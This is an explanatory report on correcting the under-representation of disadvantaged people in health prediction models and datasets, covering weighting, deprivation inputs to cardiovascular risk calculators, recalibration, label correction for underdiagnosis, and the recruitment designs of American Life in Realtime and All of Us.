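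If the model has no information about disadvantage, weighting raises its single prediction from 11% to 14%, because the 20 cases among disadvantaged people now count as 80 and the 90 among advantaged people count as 60. The authority will now budget for the right number of cases. But 14% is still 6 percentage points too low for disadvantaged people and 4 points too high for everyone else. The model still doesn't help the authority choose whom to help, since everyone has the same predicted risk.

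Weighting has a larger effect when the model includes a variable correlated with disadvantage, such as area deprivation. In the earlier example, 80% of disadvantaged people lived in deprived areas, compared with 20% of advantaged people.

| Model | Average prediction, disadvantaged people | Average prediction, advantaged people | Average prediction, population |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful input | 11% | 11% | 11% |
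| No useful input, weighted | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Area as an input | 12.5% | 10.8% | 11.5% |
| Area as an input, weighted | 16.1% | 12.6% | 14% |
| Disadvantage as an input | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| Actual risk | 20% | 10% | 14% |

Weighting raises the predicted risk for people in deprived areas from 13% to 17%. If the authority offers help to anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, most disadvantaged people now qualify, whereas nobody did before.

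Weighting reduces the effective sample size here too, which raises the standard error of the single prediction from 1 point to 1.7. It is still worth doing because it removes a 3-point bias.

Experiments have been less encouraging. In *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024) tested several corrections on one artificial dataset and two real ones from which they had removed some patients' outcomes. Two of the corrections weight the study's patients to resemble the target population. Compared with no correction, one of these did worse on the artificial data and the other did worse on data about COVID-19. But the tests measured only the AUC, which would not change at all with the authority's improvement from 11% to 14%. Chauhan and colleagues sensibly recommend always training an uncorrected model for comparison.

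### Adding disadvantage as an input

If the authority records who is disadvantaged and includes that information in the model, the predictions average 20% and 10%, with or without weights. Weighting a model that already has the right inputs and form only adds random error. Weighting is still useful if the model is too simple, for instance if it assumes that smoking raises everyone's risk equally when it does not. The weights then make the model fit the population as well as a model of that form can.

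The new input does not fix the shortage of records. The 20% comes from 100 people and has a standard error of 4 points, so the model could easily have learned 12% or 28%. Its estimate for disadvantaged people will still usually be closer to the truth than the weighted model's 14%. Leaving the input out would be the better choice only if the authority had records for fewer than about 40 disadvantaged people.

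In a close parallel from heart disease, *Socioeconomic Deprivation* (Kimenai, Pirondini and colleagues, 2022) tested three calculators of ten-year cardiovascular risk on data from 15,506 people in a Scottish volunteer cohort. The Scottish calculator, ASSIGN, includes the deprivation score of the patient's area, but the European SCORE2 and the American Pooled Cohort Equations do not. Before comparing groups, the researchers adjusted each calculator to the cohort's average risk.

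| Calculator | Most deprived: predicted (observed) | Middle: predicted (observed) | Least deprived: predicted (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSIGN | 8.4% (9.1%) | 6.9% (6.8%) | 6.5% (6.2%) |
| SCORE2 | 4.6% (6.4%) | 4.7% (4.6%) | 4.7% (4.0%) |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 4.7% (6.7%) | 4.9% (4.7%) | 4.9% (4.2%) |

(The calculators count different events, so each prediction should be compared only with the observed figure beside it.)

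SCORE2 predicted nearly the same average risk for all three groups, much as the authority's weighted model does. SCORE2 takes smoking into account, and 30% of the most deprived group smoked, compared with 8.5% of the least deprived. But the most deprived participants were also younger, which probably offset much of the effect of smoking on their predicted risk. SCORE2's prediction for them was 28% too low. ASSIGN's was 8% too low, which could be due to chance.

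This is good evidence for including deprivation as an input, but the cohort under-sampled deprived areas. Only 12% of participants came from the most deprived fifth of Scotland, and those who volunteered may have been healthier than their neighbours. When the researchers refitted the models with deprivation added, they also reported that it contributed significantly only in the models for men.

#### Scores in use

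Scottish doctors use the ASSIGN calculator to help decide whom to offer preventive treatment. In April 2025 Scotland's chief medical officer announced a new version, which uses the 2020 edition of the national deprivation index (Smith (2025), in *Cardiovascular (CVD) Risk Assessment*). England's similar calculator, QRISK, has included area deprivation since 2007.

The input's effect on patients is hard to judge. *Quantifying the Contribution of Statins to the Decline in Population Mean Cholesterol* found that people over 35 in more deprived parts of England were more likely to take statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, and suggests that QRISK may be part of the reason. But deprived areas also have more heart disease, which would raise statin use whichever calculator doctors used. A calculator can help only people who see a doctor, and Smith warns that those at highest risk are likely to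 be people who can't use services as they are normally organised.

In the United States, the PREVENT equations, a newer alternative to the Pooled Cohort Equations, drop race and can include a deprivation score for the patient's ZIP code. Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*, applied the score to 50,123 patients in Tennessee. Including it narrowed a gap in average predicted risk that the new equations had opened between Black patients and others, but only by lowering the average for the others. The study did not follow patients to see who fell ill, or report results by deprivation, so it can't show whether the score made predictions more accurate for poor people.

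Adding an input can also shrink the training data. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* points out that PREVENT's developers had deprivation scores for only some participants, so they built the version of the equations that uses those scores on a smaller group.

### The dispute over deprivation as an input

The argument for including deprivation is that a risk calculator without it directs treatment to the wrong people. Kimenai and Shah (2024), in *Use of social deprivation status in primary prevention cardiovascular risk scores*, argue that leaving it out may widen the existing gap in health. A deprived patient whose true risk is above the treatment threshold gets a score below it, while a prosperous patient may get treatment for a risk they don't have.

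One objection to giving a model disadvantage as an input is that the model may also learn from poor care. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes how difficult it is to use the information a characteristic carries about risk without also reproducing the group's underdiagnosis. If doctors diagnosed only 40% of the disadvantaged people who fall ill, instead of the 50% in the earlier example, the records would show a risk of 8% for them and 9% for advantaged people. The model would then rank disadvantaged people as the lower-risk group.

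This is a serious problem for illnesses that doctors often miss. It should matter less for heart attacks and strokes, most of which put people in hospital. Removing the input does not solve the problem. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues ran simulations in which one group got fewer tests. With equal testing, 34% more people in that group would have been diagnosed than an ordinary model predicted. The figure was still 30% when the model left out group membership.

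A second objection is that the input lowers expectations, and whether that matters depends on how people use the predictions. If a high predicted risk brings an offer of help, an accurate 20% benefits disadvantaged people. But suppose the authority judges clinics by comparing the number of patients who fall ill with the number the model predicted. A clinic that serves only disadvantaged people and sees 20% of them fall ill will look normal, even if better care could have reduced that to 15%, because the input builds any effects of poor care into the prediction. The same prediction would do direct harm if the authority used it to deny people an operation because they were likely to do badly.

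So the evidence supports including deprivation in a model that allocates preventive help, if its labels are reliable, but not using the same model to judge the quality of care or to withhold treatment.

Even people who want to include deprivation as an input disagree about what to measure. Kimenai and Shah acknowledge that an area's deprivation often differs from an individual's, that areas change, and that Europe has no common measure to put into SCORE2. An area index can also make predictions less accurate for some disadvantaged people. In the authority's weighted model, adding the area index raises the prediction for disadvantaged people in deprived areas from 14% to 17%. For the fifth of disadvantaged people who live elsewhere, it lowers the prediction from 14% to 11%, further from their true figure of 20%.

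### Recalibrating to population rates

*Recalibration* shifts a model's predictions to match known rates without changing how it ranks people. The authority could multiply every prediction by 14/11, which turns 11% into 14%. This has the same effect as weighting the simplest model, but it requires only the population's rate of illness, not the training records, so it is often the only repair available to someone who bought the model. Ratios of observed to expected cases, such as those for each cancer in UK Biobank, can supply the correction.

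Whether a model needs the correction depends on how the population's rate compares with the model's average prediction *for the population*. If the authority's model already includes disadvantage and correctly predicts 20% and 10%, its average prediction for the population is already 14%, so it needs no correction. It is easy to compare the population's rate with the 11% rate in the records instead and multiply the predictions by 14/11, which wrongly raises them to 25% and 13% and the population average to 18%.

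The new version of ASSIGN shows how much recalibration can change and how it can go wrong. The original was based on data from about 13,000 people recruited between 1984 and 1995, according to NHS Scotland's *What is ASSIGN?*, and heart disease has since become less common. Welsh, Kimenai and Woodward (2025) updated the average risk using 44,947 Scottish participants in two volunteer cohorts, UK Biobank and Generation Scotland, but kept the original weight on each risk factor. They then tested the new version on UK Biobank participants outside Scotland.

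| | Original: median predicted risk | Recalibrated: median predicted risk | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10.6% | 4% | 6% |
| Men | 15.1% | 8.9% | 11.4% |

Estimating new weights for all the risk factors improved the results only modestly beyond this.

The recalibrated figures look too low, though part of that may come from comparing a median with an overall rate. A few people at very high risk raise the overall rate without moving the median. The choice of cohorts is more worrying because volunteers tend to be healthier than the population. Adjusting a calculator to their average risk may make its predictions too low for Scotland, and a test on other UK Biobank volunteers would not reveal that. The calculator still uses deprivation as an input, but that can't correct an average that is too low for everyone.

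Recalibrating a model also changes who gets treatment if the treatment threshold stays the same. Smith reports that 551,408 fewer people would have been classed as high-risk at the old threshold of 20%, so Scotland cut it to 10%. But a lower threshold may not select the same people as before. Wright and colleagues found that moving from the old American equations to PREVENT, and lowering the threshold from 7.5% to 3%, increased the number of untreated white patients eligible for statins by 33% but reduced the number of untreated Black patients eligible by 5%.

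#### Recalibrating each group

With separate rates for each group, the authority could recalibrate the model for each one. Kimenai and Shah suggest this for SCORE2, with each country adjusting for deprivation using its own measure.

*Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* (Sasseville, Ouellet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 17 studies, includes one that tried two fixes on a model of cardiovascular disease, recalibrating it by group and adjusting it to equalize the groups' error rates. The differences between groups in false-positive and false-negative rates grew, and the model's overall calibration worsened.

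Some of this is unavoidable. Raising a high-risk group's predictions to their correct level puts more of its members above the threshold, so the model catches more illness but also flags more people who will stay well. If a false alarm means an unnecessary phone call from a nurse, the authority should probably accept the extra ones.

### Oversampling and separate models

*Oversampling* means copying records from the smaller group. If each disadvantaged person appears six times, the training data contain 600 disadvantaged records and 900 others, which matches the population's mixture. For most models this is another way of applying the weights. The copies add no information, so software that treats them as 600 people will calculate the standard error of the group's risk as 1.6 points instead of 4. If copies of training records end up in the test data, the model will be tested on people it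 was trained on.

Some methods copy only the records of people who had the outcome, which inflates the predicted risks. If the authority copied the records of its 20 disadvantaged people who fell ill until there were 80, equal to the 80 who stayed well, the model would learn a risk of 50% for disadvantaged people instead of 20%. The authority would then have to recalibrate the model.

The alternative is to fit a separate model for each group. This stops the larger group from dominating, and it makes sense if age, smoking and blood pressure predict illness quite differently among disadvantaged people. But the authority's model for disadvantaged people would have only 20 cases of illness to learn from. With so few cases, it is safer to fit one model that includes disadvantage as an input and perhaps allows one or two effects to differ between the groups.

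An earlier method, double prioritised correction, combined the two ideas by copying records of deaths within one group and choosing a model for that group alone (Afrose, Song and colleagues, 2022, *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*). It dealt with race and age, not socioeconomic position, and according to the paper it did not address underdiagnosis.

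Changing the mix of groups in the training data can narrow the gap in a model's accuracy between groups without making it more accurate for any of them. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, used a measure called AEquity to decide whether a model of chest X-rays should learn from equal numbers of Black and white patients or from more of one group. They report that this reduced the gap in AUC by between 29% and 96.5%, depending on the X-ray finding. For lung consolidation, where the reduction was 29%, the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.63 in white patients and from 0.65 to 0.61 in Black patients. For atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 in Black patients and did not fall in white patients. A claim that a method "reduced bias" is therefore hard to judge without each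 group's accuracy before and after.

### Correcting the labels

None of these repairs helps if the model was trained to predict the wrong outcome, but sometimes the data already include a better one. Gulamali and colleagues used AEquity to compare possible labels for choosing patients who need extra care. AEquity estimates how much data a simple model would need to learn the patterns in each group's records. The estimates for Black and white patients differed clearly among those classed as high-risk by cost, but not among those classed as high-risk by their number of chronic illnesses, which suggests that the second label picks out similar patients in both groups. The comparison needed only 1,024 patients, but it can't reveal that *every* available label is wrong, and chronic illnesses also go undiagnosed.

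Sasseville and colleagues concluded that the most promising of the methods they reviewed were changing labels, reweighting data, and using software to extract information from doctors' notes. One such program reduced the number of missing vital signs, such as blood pressure, by 31%. In a study of postpartum depression among women on Medicaid, white women had more recorded depression than Black women, but population surveys suggested that doctors were missing cases in Black women. Reweighting reduced the resulting bias more than removing race from the model did.

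The review provides only weak support for any one method. Its search ended in November 2022, 15 of its 17 studies were American, and only five considered socioeconomic status or a proxy such as insurance. The studies also measured bias in different ways, so nobody can use them to rank the methods.

If the authority knows how often doctors miss the illness, it can correct each group's rate. Suppose again that doctors diagnose 90% of ill advantaged people and 50% of ill disadvantaged people, so that the recorded rates are 9% and 10%. Dividing each rate by the share diagnosed gives the true risks, 10% and 20%. The correction makes the estimates less precise. For disadvantaged people, dividing by 50% doubles the standard error from 3 percentage points to 6. The result also depends heavily on the 50%, which has to come from a study that tested everybody. If the true share were 40%, the risk would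 be 25%. The correction fixes the group's average but doesn't identify which people have the illness.

#### Estimating missed illness from test records

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose a way to estimate missed illness when no such study exists. It applies to diseases that get steadily worse, and uses the dates and results of tests and the stage of the disease at each diagnosis. If doctors usually diagnose one group at a late stage, they have probably been testing that group too little.

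The method is a *hidden Markov model*, which treats each person's true condition as an unseen stage that can only move forwards: healthy, early disease, late disease. A test reveals the person's stage at that moment. The software finds the rates of illness, progression and testing that best explain the observed results. It then estimates the probability that each undiagnosed person in the under-tested group would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested them as often as a well-tested group. It uses those probabilities to fill in new labels for training an ordinary prediction model.

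The method needs three strong assumptions to distinguish slow diagnosis from fast-progressing disease: tests are never wrong, early disease progresses at the same rate in every group, and doctors find late disease equally quickly in everyone. The last two are doubtful for disadvantaged people, who may have other illnesses that speed up the disease and may put off seeing a doctor even when they feel very unwell.

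The researchers simulated 50,000 people, a fifth of them in a group that was tested for early disease half as often as the rest. The table shows what the ratio of actual to predicted diagnoses in that group would have been if everyone had been tested equally. A ratio above 1 means the model's predictions were too low.

| Simulation | Ordinary model | Model with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1.34 | 1.01 |
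| Tests miss 10% of early and 5% of late disease | 1.33 | 1.20 |

When disease progressed about 30% faster in the under-tested group, the corrected model overshot, with a ratio of 0.90.

They then applied the method to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 UK Biobank participants. Diabetes had by far the largest influence on testing, multiplying the odds of a urine test by about ten. People in the most deprived fifth of areas had slightly *higher* odds of a test than others (odds ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.17), perhaps because they had other illnesses that the analysis did not include. For people without diabetes, correcting the labels changed the ratio from 1.55 to 1.01.

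That last result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers checked the model against labels that their own method had filled in. The 1.01 shows only that the new model fits those labels, which may be wrong. The blood tests that UK Biobank gave participants at enrolment could provide a partial check. The finding on deprivation is still a useful warning against assuming that doctors test poor people less. An authority that raised disadvantaged people's rates on that assumption could introduce an error where there was none.

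### Predicting only for people the data cover

The last option is to stop using the model for people unlike those it learned from. Chauhan and colleagues built two versions of this. The first, T-Net, uses two separate neural networks. One is trained on everybody, included or excluded, to predict whether a person with given characteristics would have been in the study. The other is trained only on the included people to predict illness. It makes a prediction for a new patient only if the first network classifies the patient as similar to the study's participants. Otherwise, the patient is referred to a clinician without a prediction. The second version, MT-Net, does both tasks in a single network with shared early layers, which helps when data are scarce.

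Both methods require data on the characteristics of people who were left out, but not on their outcomes. They also assume that those characteristics explain who was left out.

The tests used artificial data, a US telephone survey with 70,692 records on diabetes, and Mexican government data on 20,352 people tested for COVID-19. The researchers hid the outcomes of between 5% and 40% of people, chosen by a random combination of characteristics. On the two real datasets, T-Net's AUC stayed within 0.005 of that of an ideal comparison in which the researchers knew exactly who was covered. Methods that tried to predict for everyone often did much worse for the excluded people. On the artificial data, three of the best of these methods were about as accurate as guessing for that group.

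T-Net's second network is the same as the uncorrected model, so T-Net's good scores do not mean that it predicts illness any better. The only difference is that the researchers scored T-Net on the people it selected for prediction and the uncorrected model on everyone. The results show that the first network was good at identifying who was covered, but they are not evidence about poverty in particular, because the researchers did not exclude people for being poor.

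The people left out get no prediction, and for the authority they would be the people it is worried about. Suppose it trains the first network on the same combined file as before, its 1,000 records plus a random 1,000 residents. The network gives a disadvantaged person a 20% chance of belonging to the records (100 out of 500) and an advantaged person a 60% chance. With a cut-off of 50%, the authority would make no predictions for any disadvantaged residents, who are 40% of the population and 57% of the people who will fall ill. The records could have supplied a rough but usable estimate of their risk.

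Chauhan and colleagues recognise that withholding predictions for some people could deepen inequalities if those people belong to marginalised groups. They argue that sending patients to a clinician does not harm their care, whereas a wrong prediction might. This is reasonable in a hospital, where a clinician will see the patient anyway, but much less so if the model is used to select people for a programme or if the person has no regular doctor.

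Restricting the model makes most sense for people who had no chance of entering the data, since no weight or input can recover their risk. The authority would still have to decide what happens to them. It could offer the programme to everyone for whom the model makes no prediction, which would cost more but would avoid refusing people help because they are missing from the records.

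## Collecting data that include disadvantaged people

The health authority will have to collect more data to learn about people who had no chance of entering its records. It can start by looking at the losses in its last attempt, which produced usable records for 100 of the 4,000 disadvantaged residents it invited and 900 of the 6,000 others. The table shows the usable records it would have had if it had changed one thing.

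| Change | Disadvantaged people | Everyone else | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 0.25 |
| Lend devices, so that both groups link a device or record at the same rate | 150 | 900 | 0.36 |
| Close every gap after enrolment | 225 | 900 | 0.50 |
| Close the gap at enrolment | 267 | 900 | 0.57 |
| Invite 16,000 disadvantaged people and 4,000 others | 400 | 600 | 1.00 |

The largest loss of participants came at enrolment, which limits how much lending devices would have helped. The last change produces the right mix of participants, but each disadvantaged person is still as likely to refuse as before.

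### Choosing whom to invite

A study that takes anyone who signs up will mostly get people who hear about research and have time for it. In *probability sampling*, researchers pick people at random from a list, so everyone on the list has a known chance of being invited. They also know whom they invited, so they can count the refusals in each group.

*American Life in Realtime* (Chaturvedi, Angrisani and colleagues, 2023) describes the design of a US study of wearable data, also called American Life in Realtime (ALiR). The study invited members of the Understanding America Study, an internet panel that recruits from a random sample of US addresses, and 1,038 people enrolled. The panel now has about 15,000 members.

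Lists of addresses miss some people. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, runs a similar panel and estimates that postal addresses cover 92% of the US population. Its staff raised coverage to 97% by visiting selected areas and listing the homes there. People who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas may still be missing.

Refusals are usually a bigger problem. OPRE (2024), a US government research office, warns that low response rates can bring back the selection bias that probability sampling is meant to avoid. UK Biobank had an excellent list to invite people from, a national register, but only 5.5% of those invited took part. The authority would probably do better to invite fewer people and spend the savings on phone calls and home visits to those who don't reply.

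*Oversampling* during data collection means inviting more people from a group than its share of the population would require. This adds information, unlike copying training records, which is also called oversampling. The American Voices Project, which interviews Americans about their everyday lives, chose neighbourhoods with a probability that depended on poverty. ALiR oversampled people without a bachelor's degree and people from several racial and ethnic minorities, then supplied weights to restore the population's proportions.

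Oversampling solves the problem of small numbers, but the people who accept may still be unrepresentative of disadvantaged people. In an earlier example, the disadvantaged people who joined had regular working hours and gained 3 percentage points from the shift-work programme, while disadvantaged people as a whole gained 1. If the authority sent 16,000 invitations and got 400 more people like those who joined, its representation ratio would be 1, but it would estimate the average effect as 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6 points, when the true figure is 2.8. Oversampling by area also misses poor people in prosperous neighbourhoods.

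### Making it easier to take part

In All of Us, giving free Fitbits to additional participants raised the share of people with household incomes under $25,000 in the activity data from 9% to 15%, and their number from 2,898 to 8,151, according to counts in Patten and colleagues. The larger number makes it easier to study this group separately.

The people given a Fitbit were less representative by education than by income. Adults with no more than a high-school education are 39% of American adults, but they were only about 7% of the Fitbit owners and 13% of the recipients, giving representation ratios of 0.17 and 0.33. Age may explain the difference between the education and income results, since 34% of recipients were 65 or over, compared with 18% of owners, and retired graduates can have low incomes without having been poor for most of their lives.

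The giveaway could reach only people who had already joined All of Us, through a healthcare provider or on its website. Participants also give consent and answer surveys online, so a free watch is of little use to someone who can't get online. ALiR gave people without internet access a tablet with a mobile connection. It also made its app work on many kinds of phone and ran a helpdesk.

#### Payment

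Studies can pay people for their time. All of Us pays $25 for giving samples such as blood or saliva, according to *Physical Activity Trajectories Preceding Incident Major Depressive Disorder Diagnosis* (2026), and ALiR gave participants points they could exchange for money. But $25 may not cover the wages lost by missing a shift. The Understanding America Study's *ALiR Informed Consent* also states that payments count as taxable income and that the university must report totals of $600 or more in a year to the tax authorities, so someone whose benefits depend on a low income might reasonably hesitate.

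Paying people does not remove their mistrust. Chaturvedi and colleagues expected mistrust and worries about privacy to keep some people away even with free equipment, and gave this as a reason for oversampling. The authority could test how payment affects participation by offering randomly chosen amounts to the first 2,000 people it invites and comparing how many accept at each amount.

#### Community clinics

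A clinic can enrol people during a visit they were making anyway, through staff they may already trust. This may persuade people who would ignore a letter from a university. All of Us has more than 340 sites, according to *Impact of Downregulated Inflammation via the IL6R Asp358Ala Variant on Atrial Fibrillation*, a heart study that used its data. However, recruitment is then concentrated where the participating clinics are. Patten and colleagues found the most Fitbit participants in states such as Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, where the programme has large healthcare partners. People who rarely see a doctor remain hard to reach wherever they live.

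Clinics also recruit people who are sicker than their neighbours. In the earlier example, 60% of disadvantaged people have a long-term condition that gives them a 30% risk of illness, and the rest have a 5% risk. If people with the condition are twice as likely to be at the clinic, they will make up 75% of the disadvantaged recruits, whose average risk will be 24% instead of 20%. If the authority recruited everyone else online, the difference in risk between the groups would look larger than it is. It should recruit both groups by the same routes, or at least record which route each person took.

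### Registries as an alternative

Researchers can avoid recruitment by using existing data. *FAIR enough*, which argues for wider use of such data in research, points out that these data include enough people in small groups to study how treatment effects vary, and that recruiting as many for a single study would be too expensive.

Whole-population registries include disadvantaged people most fully because they remove most of the barriers to taking part in a volunteer study. In Denmark, every resident has an identity number and hospitals report to national registers, so nobody has to volunteer, own a smartwatch or take time off work to be included. Researchers can link these records to data on income and education.

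Registries don't remove barriers to care, so they still miss undiagnosed illness. They also leave out people who live in a country without being registered there. They contain only what somebody had a reason to record, which may not include smoking or weight. Creating a registry also takes a country a long time.

Where a registry exists, the authority could use it for most purposes and recruit a small random sample for the rest. If it tested 400 disadvantaged people for the illness, whether or not their doctors had noticed anything, it could estimate the group's risk to within about 4 percentage points. That would show whether the registry's rate was too low, provided most of those invited agreed to the test.

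### What American Life in Realtime shows

ALiR drew a random sample with oversampling, gave participants free equipment and paid them. USC Schaeffer Center's *Biomedical expert designs health dataset representing all demographic groups* reports that 67% of participants had not completed college and 57% had a chronic condition. In All of Us, 31% of the people who shared data from their own Fitbit had no college degree, compared with 43% of those who were given a Fitbit.

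Chaturvedi and colleagues write that, in their experience, providing the hardware "eliminated sociodemographic disparities in participation rates", but their 2023 article gives no participation rates by group. The make-up of the cohort can't support the claim either, because oversampling would raise the number of people without degrees even if they refused more often. The claim also concerns only people who had already joined the panel. Suppose 10% of disadvantaged people and 20% of others agree to join a panel, and half of those who join from each group then accept a Fitbit. Participation rates among panel members would be equal, but a disadvantaged person would still be half as likely as others to end up in the Fitbit study.

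In October 2025 the team reported in *PNAS Nexus* that a model trained on ALiR to detect COVID-19 had an AUC of 0.84, both in the sample and outside it. A model trained on data from 14,133 device owners in All of Us did 22% to 40% worse in older women and non-white participants. The result favours careful sampling, since ALiR had less than a tenth as many people.

This evidence is weaker for poverty because the reported losses are for groups defined by age, sex and race. A model that fails for older women will not necessarily fail for people with low incomes.

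The two cohorts also differed in their devices, sources of health data and dates. Everyone in ALiR got the same model of Fitbit, while the Fitbit data in All of Us came from 41 models with different sensors. ALiR asked about health in frequent surveys, whereas All of Us gets many of its diagnoses from health records, which are less complete for poorer people. The Fitbit data also cover different periods, and some of the All of Us data are from long before the pandemic. Any of these differences could make a predictive model transfer badly, and comparing one cohort with another can't separate their effects from the effect of sampling.

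ALiR is also small. If a subgroup has 200 people and 20 of them catch COVID-19, the 95% margin of error around an AUC of 0.84 is about 0.11 either way. In a group of that size, a 40% drop would be hard to attribute to chance, but a 22% drop would be less certain, particularly if the team compared several groups.

Researchers could run a fairer test within All of Us. They could train one model on people who used their own Fitbits and another on the same number of people who were given one, then test both on low-income participants whose data neither model had seen. Both models would use the same surveys and health record system. The devices and dates would still differ somewhat, but researchers could match participants on both.

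The team also had an interest in the result, since it was comparing its own dataset with another. Evidation, a health data company, built the study app, and two of the 2023 article's eight authors worked there. The company was a partner from the start, when the US National Institutes of Health awarded $1.2 million over four years (Evidation, 2020). It later announced a further partnership to add wearable data to the panel. The 2023 article declares no competing interests. None of this makes the finding wrong, and other researchers can register to use the data and check the result.

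#### What a small sample can do

ALiR's budget comes to about $1,160 per participant. This is only a rough guide to the cost of such a study, because the grant also paid for new methods and the team did not have to build the panel from nothing.

With 1,038 people, ALiR is better suited to testing models of common conditions than to training models of rare ones. The authority needed about 320 disadvantaged people who fell ill to estimate a model's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. Even if everybody in ALiR were disadvantaged, 31% of them would have to fall ill to provide that many cases. Chaturvedi and colleagues hoped to expand ALiR as the panel grew. They expected the panel to reach 20,000 people by 2025, but it has about 15,000.

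### How All of Us compares

All of Us aims to enrol at least a million people, with an emphasis on groups that research has tended to leave out. It had more than 884,000 participants by June 2026, according to *11 million days of longitudinal Fitbit data reveal novel future health insights*. The most recent breakdown by race and ethnicity is from November 2024, when *Epidemiology and Comorbidities of Psychodermatologic Conditions* reported a cohort of 844,490 people, of whom 18.65% were Black, 15.65% Hispanic and 3.35% Asian.

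These figures are impressive for a volunteer study, but they describe the whole cohort, and a researcher may be using only part of it. Among people with Fitbit activity data, about 7% were Black and 7% Hispanic. (The two sources may classify people of more than one race differently, though that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.)

Descriptions of All of Us often mention that more than 80% of participants come from historically under-represented groups, but readers can infer little from this about how many are poor. Patten and colleagues include older adults and rural residents among the people the programme particularly wants to reach, so a wealthy retired surgeon might count. They also report that the dataset is older, more female and more highly educated than the US population, and they advise researchers to use weights when comparing it with the general population.

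All of Us has thousands of low-income participants with wearable data, so it is much more useful for studying differences among disadvantaged people. ALiR has far fewer, but its researchers know how it selected them, so it is the better check on whether a result holds for the population. A developer could reasonably train a model on All of Us and test it on ALiR.

### What the documentation should state

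People who reuse a dataset can't judge it without knowing how people came to be included in it. The international project STANDING Together has published recommendations on bias in health datasets, but there is little guidance for some newer kinds of data. For example, Song and colleagues found little on how to report studies that use data from people's own phones and watches.

The checks described so far suggest what a user needs. The table uses the authority's original 1,000 records as an example.

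| What to state | The authority's entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | All residents, with the age range, area and dates |
| How people could enter | Letters to a representative 10,000 residents |
| Who could not enter | People without a device or health record to link |
| Measure of disadvantage | Household income, with the cut-off and the number who did not answer |
| Disadvantaged people left at each step | 4,000 invited, 400 enrolled, 200 linked, 125 with enough data, 100 analysed |
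| Everyone else left at each step | 6,000, 1,600, 1,200, 1,000 and 900 |
| Cleaning rules | Dropping incomplete answers removed 25 disadvantaged people and 100 others |
| How illness was recorded | Doctors' diagnoses, with no test given to everyone |
| Benchmark and weights | Census, 40% disadvantaged; weights of 4 and 0.67 |

A user could calculate every representation ratio from this table and would know that the records can't show how much illness went undiagnosed. The authority should add the number of people in each group who fell ill, so users can tell whether there are enough cases for their purpose.

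Small omissions in a dataset can mislead even careful users. Patten and colleagues counted 59,018 people who had shared Fitbit data with All of Us, but only 52,860 of them had an entry in the table of devices. Carrier and Navalta counted exactly 52,860 Fitbit owners and described everyone else as having no Fitbit record. About 6,000 people who had shared Fitbit data therefore seem to have been counted as non-owners. They are only 1% of that group, so the error probably changed little, but a note beside the table of devices could have prevented it. A field recording who supplied each device would also help, because Patten and colleagues had to work this out from consent records and the date of each person's first data.

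Privacy limits how much detail a dataset's owner can publish. All of Us does not release counts below 20, so its table of Fitbit participants does not show exactly how many left school before fifth grade. The owner can combine small categories or give a range, as long as the table still includes the group.

### Whether more data collection is fair

Better sampling places more demands on disadvantaged people. If the authority has 100,000 residents and sends 16,000 invitations to disadvantaged residents and 4,000 to everyone else, a disadvantaged resident will be six times as likely to get one as any other resident. Those who accept may give up considerable time and privacy. ALiR asked participants to wear a Fitbit day and night for a year, charge it every three or four days and answer regular surveys. Participants also agreed that researchers could reuse their data, without names, in future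 studies without asking them again.

The consent form told participants that, in return, they "may or may not receive any benefit". Those who left before supplying 90 days of data within the first 150 days had to return the device. This rule protects the budget, but it may disproportionately affect people with unstable lives, whom the researchers particularly wanted to keep.

*The funhouse mirror*, a critique of personalised healthcare, quotes an All of Us video that promises to "unlock mysteries, heal the sick and eradicate disease", and notes that the programme presents participation as a way for people to learn about their own health. The critique points out that such personal data gain their meaning from comparison with data from many other people. Even participants who get all their data back may learn little from them, and the treatments that eventually result may go first to people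 with better insurance.

The usual reply is that being left out is worse, and this has some merit. Most of the ill people whom the authority's model would miss are disadvantaged, so data that fixed this would mostly help the group that supplied them. But the benefit comes from the help the authority then offers. If it can't afford to offer more help, a more accurate model won't benefit the people who wore the watches.

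Before asking anyone for data, the authority should decide how the results could change what it does. If it would run the shift-work programme whatever the data showed, the money for collecting them would be better spent on evening appointments. If the results could change its decision, it should use a registry if one can answer the question, and otherwise recruit only as many people as the question needs. It should pay participants properly and let them keep the watch.

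The objection applies differently to registries. Being included takes none of people's time, but they usually have little say in how researchers use their records. Someone who would have refused a volunteer study because they distrust the authorities may be in the registry anyway. This makes the data more complete, and it gives the authority that runs the registry a stronger duty to explain what it is doing with people's records.
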